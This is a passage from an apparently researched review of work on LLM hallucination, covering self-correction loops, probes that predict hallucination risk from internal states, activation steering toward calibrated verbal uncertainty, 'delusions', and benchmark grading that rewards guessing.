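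4. A separate measure, CTRLEval, rates the answer's consistency with the background text, and the model revises the answer if the rating is low.
5. A last check compares the answer's meaning with the question's. If they are too far apart, the whole process starts again.

The factuality score is

F(k) = Σ log P(k_t | k_<t, T(D, Q)),

where k_t is each token of the background text. T is a prompt containing the question Q, some worked examples D and an instruction to write verifiable, objective and reliably sourced knowledge. The score therefore measures how probable a language model finds the text after an instruction to be factual. (The cut-off was −1.0, which a sum over a whole paragraph would almost never reach, so the team probably averaged over tokens.)

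The main automatic measure, MedNLI, uses a model to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference material (1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The average score rose for all four models on all five datasets. On PubMedQA, ChatGPT improved from 0.585 to 0.682, Vicuna from 0.468 to 0.638, and Alpaca-LoRA from 0.094 to 0.464. Revision seems to have caused the gain, since ChatGPT scored only 0.518 when it wrote background knowledge but didn't revise anything. The gains on CTRLEval are less informative, because the loop uses CTRLEval to decide when to stop.

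Human judges, who evaluated only PubMedQA answers, found much smaller improvements. The share of ChatGPT's sentences that were wrong or unverifiable fell from 8.06% to 6.33%, and Vicuna's fell from 8.69% to 7.38%. The judges saw about 50 answers per system, so these differences may amount to only a few sentences. Ji and colleagues said the method was not ready for real-world use and should complement others, such as retrieval.

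### Can a model correct its own errors?

The loop never consults a medical source, so a common misconception can get a good factuality score if the language model assigns it a high probability. An answer based on that misconception would then pass the consistency check too. When the score is low, the prompt describes the model's text as "not strongly supported by empirical evidence", although the loop has not checked any evidence.

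Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a general version of this objection in the same month, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their answers without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school maths problems. Some earlier studies had found improvements, but only because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone works in general tasks. They found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program.

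In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) ran the closest later test to Ji's. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their own answers to multiple-choice questions up to ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on US licensing questions, but fell from 70.8% to 69.0% on PubMedQA and from 91.39% to 90.57% on Spanish exam questions. GPT-4o-mini did no better overall. These findings make a large gain in medical accuracy less likely, but they don't refute the 2023 results, because the tests did not use Ji's scores and thresholds, and choosing an option is different from writing an answer.

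A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, helps explain why good models gain so little. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − A)·R − A·H,

where A is the starting accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. With GPT-4o's 91.39% on the Spanish questions, R would have to be more than ten times H just to break even.

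Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Revision helped a lot elsewhere. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on maths problems, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Choosing which answers to revise can also help. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% on BoolQ when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when a classifier selected which ones to revise. Ji's loop uses a simple form of selection, rewriting only text that scores below a threshold.

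Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often check their work without a separate prompt. These checks seem to achieve little. In *First Try Matters* (2025), the text after a model's first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that models repeat their errors. On an open-ended task, reflection raised every model's pass rate, but 85.36% of attempts repeated the original type of failure.

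The best evidence for self-correction comes from tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic problems whose proposed solutions are easy to verify. Self-review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong. The benefit extended beyond puzzles, with smaller gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20%.

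Models may also be able to find more of their own errors than they normally do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines errors that models correct in a user's input but miss in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that these misses occurred at an average rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89.3%.

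The objection seems strongest for facts that a model never learned or learned wrongly, because rereading an answer cannot supply them. Self-review is more promising for slips, such as an answer that contradicts itself or misses the question. *Med-HEAL* (2026), a medical method, combines self-critique with retrieved examples of past errors, and it improved five open models by 1% to 9%. Simpler uses of the same examples did not work well, which suggests that the self-critique helped.

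### What current systems still use

RHO's broad idea of giving a model outside facts is now common as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), this significantly reduces hallucination in question answering as long as the search finds a correct reference. RHO's guess about Windtalkers shows what can happen without a correct reference.

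Self-checking is also still in use, though reasoning models now do much of it in their normal output, without a separate prompt for each step. Researchers still study prompted self-checking, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) benchmarks it alongside methods that use search tools or extra training. It is unclear whether any current system uses ObjMLM or RHO's method of adding graph vectors to words.

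## Estimating the risk of a false answer and expressing doubt

A model that can't correct an error may still be able to warn the user about it. Ji worked on two ways to do this. One predicts from the question alone whether a model is likely to hallucinate, and the other changes the wording of an answer to match the model's confidence.

### Predicting hallucination from the question

As a language model processes a question, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations or internal states. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether these numbers could be used to predict if the model would hallucinate before it wrote anything. The paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models.

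The team had Llama 2 7B respond to queries from more than 700 datasets, covering 15 types of task, and scored each response with three automatic measures. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, QuestEval is a question-based check like FeQA, and a natural language inference model predicts whether one text implies another. The team labeled a query safe if the inference model classified the response as supported and both other scores were above their medians. They labeled it risky if the model classified the response as unsupported and both other scores were below their medians. Queries with mixed results got no label, so the test apparently left out many of the hardest cases.

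The probe is a small network that computes

H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x))).

Here x holds the activations for the query's last token, which can reflect every token before it. The team trained the matrices up, gate and down on the labelled queries. SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses some signals and passes others.

The probe's accuracy averaged 84.32% over the 15 task types. It was 76.90% on translation and 96.00% on number conversion, which also had the lowest hallucination rate, making high accuracy easier to get. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was almost useless because it nearly always said yes. The probe took 0.05 seconds per query, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a response, so a system could use it to decide whether to search for documents before responding.

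The probe generalizes less well than its average score suggests. When trained on question answering, it scored 73.32% on unfamiliar question-answering datasets and 78.83% on ANAH, but 65.10% on translation. A probe trained on translation scored 37.50% on question answering.

Ji and colleagues interpret the results as a form of self-awareness, but the probe probably detects mostly how hard a question is for models of this kind. When they used the internal states of a different model, Mistral 7B, to predict Llama 2's hallucinations, accuracy fell by less than four points on each of four tasks. In a second experiment, a probe could tell with about 80% accuracy whether a BBC headline was from 2020, and had probably been in Llama 2's training data, or from 2024. This result is also ambiguous because the headlines could still contain clues to their date, even though the team matched the two sets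 for length and meaning.

The probe can't show which part of an answer is false, because it runs before the model answers. In one failure, it predicted a good response to a question about a tough, flexible connective tissue that contains collagen. The model answered ligaments, but the reference answer was cartilage. No human judges checked the labels, so the 84.32% figure measures agreement with automatic scores.

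### Semantic and verbal uncertainty

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines answers that sound certain even though the model would answer differently if asked again. Joint first authors Ji and Lei Yu did the work as interns at Meta FAIR, and it appeared at EMNLP 2025.

Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. The team measured it with semantic entropy, an existing method that samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes

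SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers. The ten answers fell into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.42.

Dividing by the maximum for ten answers, ln 10 or about 2.30, gives 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grouping is imperfect, because the group of three includes answers of both 1954 and 1955.

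Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording conveys to a listener:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C),

where U is the answer, C is the question and P is the claim. Suppose someone asks for the 29th largest city in England. If the answer "Bournemouth" leaves a listener 95% sure that this is right, its verbal uncertainty is 0.05. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves the listener 40% sure, the figure is 0.60.

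A second LLM scores how decisive each answer would sound to a listener, and the answer's verbal uncertainty is 1 minus that score. One example in the LLM's instructions gives 0.8 to an answer that starts with "I think", so its verbal uncertainty is 0.2. An answer of "I don't know" scores 0, so its verbal uncertainty is 1. A question's verbal uncertainty is the average over its sampled answers, which would be 0.6 for these two.

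The two uncertainties often diverge. For Llama 3.1 8B, their correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open, which uses real Google searches, and 0.05 on PopQA, which has questions about people, places and other entities.

### Steering answers towards doubt

Ji and colleagues found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls how much doubt it expresses. They collected questions that the model answered with almost no doubt (verbal uncertainty of 0.05 or less) and with a lot of it (0.9 or more). At each layer, they averaged the activations for the last token of the questions in each set and took the difference:

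r = (m_uncertain − m_certain) / ‖m_uncertain − m_certain‖.

The division gives r a length of 1. Adding r to the activations made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. The team had used the same LLM scoring method to select the questions and judge the results, so they found the direction again using similarity to stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". The new direction had the same effect, which is fairly strong evidence that the direction controls hedging.

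Their calibration method acts on answers that a detector flags as likely hallucinations. It changes the activations h at the chosen layers to

h + α r, where α = clip(SU − VU, 0, α_max).

SU is semantic entropy on the 0 to 1 scale, and "clip" keeps α between zero and a maximum. If semantic uncertainty is 0.62 and verbal uncertainty is 0.10, α is 0.52. If the answer already expresses more doubt than it needs to, α is zero. (The gap can't exceed 1, yet the maximum was 3.0 for one model and 4.0 for another, so the team probably also rescaled the gap.)

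These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Open, as percentages of all questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Refused | 9.1 | 19.6 |
| Wrong | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Wrong and confident | 40.2 | 26.2 |

Confident hallucinations fell by 14 points. Of that drop, 7.5 points came from fewer wrong answers and 6.5 from answers that were still wrong but now expressed doubt. Refusals rose by 10.5 points, and correct answers fell by 3. The method doesn't give the model any new information, and correct answers fell slightly in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets.

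The often quoted reduction of about 30% is relative. On NQ-Open, a drop of 14 points from 40.2% is a 35% reduction. Averaged over the three datasets, the relative reduction ranged from 21% for Llama 3.1 70B to 38% for Mistral 7B, or from 6.2 to 17.8 points.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the direction. When the team added random vectors of the same strength, confident hallucinations on NQ-Open fell to 35.2%, and that drop is over a third of the full effect. On TriviaQA, random vectors cut them from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real direction only cut them to 19.0%. The direction clearly matters on NQ-Open and PopQA, but the evidence from TriviaQA is weak.

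In one example, Llama correctly named the Harlem as the third river around Manhattan. With the amount of steering, α, at 0.14 or 0.70, it still named the Harlem but said it was uncertain, and at 1.4 it refused to answer. In another example, Llama's sampled answers all correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National, but they disagreed about details such as the jockey and the finishing time. This raised the semantic entropy to 1.83, and after calibration the model said it couldn't provide the winner.

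The Grand National problem would probably be worse in long answers, because many more details can vary. Ji and colleagues tested only answers of about a sentence. A biography might contain twenty claims, two of them doubtful, and their experiments don't show whether the method could hedge only those two.

### Using both uncertainties to detect errors

The team also used the two uncertainties to detect hallucinations. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that isn't one (50% for random guessing).

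Combining verbal and semantic uncertainty beat semantic uncertainty alone in all nine pairs of model and dataset. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points on TriviaQA (79.21% to 79.71%) and 0.73 points on NQ-Open. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, from 53.44% to 75.43%, but verbal uncertainty alone did slightly better there, at 75.66%.

For Llama, the combined detector was slightly less accurate than semantic uncertainty alone on all three datasets. In a separate breakdown of Llama's NQ-Open answers, 28.3% were hallucinations. If the detection test had the same mix, a detector that never flagged anything would be 71.7% accurate, compared with 70.3% for the combined detector.

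Sampling ten answers to every question is slow, so the team also trained probes to predict both uncertainties from the question. With the probes, AUROC on NQ-Open fell from 66.02% to 57.15%, not far above chance, though Ji and colleagues emphasise that accuracy stayed about the same. Calibration with these predictions still worked fairly well on NQ-Open, cutting confident hallucinations to 28.5%. On TriviaQA it only cut them from 23.3% to 22.3%, a smaller reduction than random vectors had achieved with the sampled uncertainties.

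### Confident and consistent errors

Calibrating to semantic uncertainty can help only if a model's wrong answers vary. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama kept reading "a third" as 3 and answering 6 instead of two-thirds. The semantic entropy was zero, so the method had no basis for adding doubt.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on which Ji is seventh of ten authors, defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in correct answers on the same dataset. The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence.

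The share of errors that count as delusions depends heavily on how confidence is measured. On TriviaQA, delusions made up 20.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors by agreement, 25.5% by token probability and up to 69.1% by stated confidence. Xu and colleagues call the confidence in these errors abnormal, but their threshold is only an average. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, perhaps half of all errors would exceed it. Agreement and token probability, at 20% and 25%, are therefore informative, though they miss many errors.

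This problem may be worse in larger models. Measured by agreement, delusions made up 53.2% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors, although it made fewer errors overall. This may help explain why calibration helped Llama 3.1 70B less than it helped the 8B model. But the trend isn't universal, since delusions' share of errors rose on TriviaQA but fell on NQ between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B.

Delusions were also harder to remove. Models were less likely to decline the questions that produced them, even after training on examples of refusal, and were more likely to repeat the answer when asked to reconsider. Retrieval worked much better. With 20 relevant passages, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 69.3% to 88.2%, and delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of all answers. Requiring three other models to agree cut delusions to 1.2%, but left only 31.1% of questions with a correct answer.

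One cause of delusions seems to be interference between similar training examples. In an experiment with fictional entities, an average of 27 training questions resembled each delusion and had the same answer. Removing such examples cut the error rate from 6.8% to 3.8% and nearly eliminated delusions.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give another explanation, in which a common association overrides what the question requires. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be there. In a test that required choosing between two similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model configurations. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions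 about the relevant facts. Such errors may well be consistent, which would make them hard to detect with semantic entropy, but Hu and colleagues' results don't settle this.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to how developers train and test models. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates without hedging. Ji and Yu's method targets this kind of error.

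The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. A model can act as a judge by accepting any statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge a birthday it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

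Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always pays. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Their remedy is to state a penalty L for wrong answers in the question itself. A guess then earns

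p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for that threshold.)

Ji and Yu's results fit this argument well. Under ordinary grading, their method lowers Llama's NQ-Open score from 50.7 to 47.7. It breaks even at a penalty of 0.4, and at a penalty of 1 it raises the score from 10.5 to 15.0. At that penalty it improves the score in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it in every one.

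Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found the same trade-off in stronger models. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty, without having it answer twice, raised the score to 0.18.

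That result suggests that an instruction can achieve part of what calibration does. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Even when told the penalties, they were poor at estimating when they were likely to be wrong, so better estimates of uncertainty would still help. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain, but abstaining at the right time depends on such estimates.

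The argument about incentives is convincing for test scores. It's harder to show how much those scores shape the models that developers release, and the experiment didn't measure this. The proposed grading also makes no allowance for hedging. On NQ-Open, 6.5% of answers were wrong but now expressed doubt, and the grading would count them as ordinary errors, although Ji and Yu's method is designed to produce this kind of wording. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess".

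### How reliable are the detectors' scores?

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE to decide. A correct but wordy answer can score badly because few of its words appear in a short reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and an LLM judge with human judgements of 200 answers. Agreement with the human judgements was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the LLM judge. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

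Several detectors did much worse with labels from the LLM judge. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31%. EigenScore, a detector that Ji and Yu's method had beaten, fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Answer length alone often predicted errors as well as complex detectors did.

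In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy did best of the six detectors for every combination of model and dataset when an LLM judged correctness, with AUROCs between 0.701 and 0.832. This supports Ji and Yu's decision to use it. They also used an LLM to judge correctness, so the criticism of ROUGE doesn't apply to their main results. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those in *The Illusion of Progress*, because only the latter counts refusals as hallucinations. A comparison with answer length would still have made Ji and Yu's detection results more convincing.

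The 2024 probe is more vulnerable to this criticism because ROUGE-L helped decide its labels. The other two measures should have removed some of the labeling mistakes, but the probe may partly have learned which questions lead to long answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which came out two months after the criticism, still labels an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.5.

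LLM judges make mistakes too, and the datasets contain errors. Ji and colleagues list several consistent answers wrongly marked as hallucinations. In one case, Llama correctly named the yacht America, but the judge rejected it. In another, Llama correctly explained nuclear fission, but the reference answers included "Split (album)". Xu and colleagues also used TriviaQA, so some of the delusions they report may be correct answers that were mislabeled.
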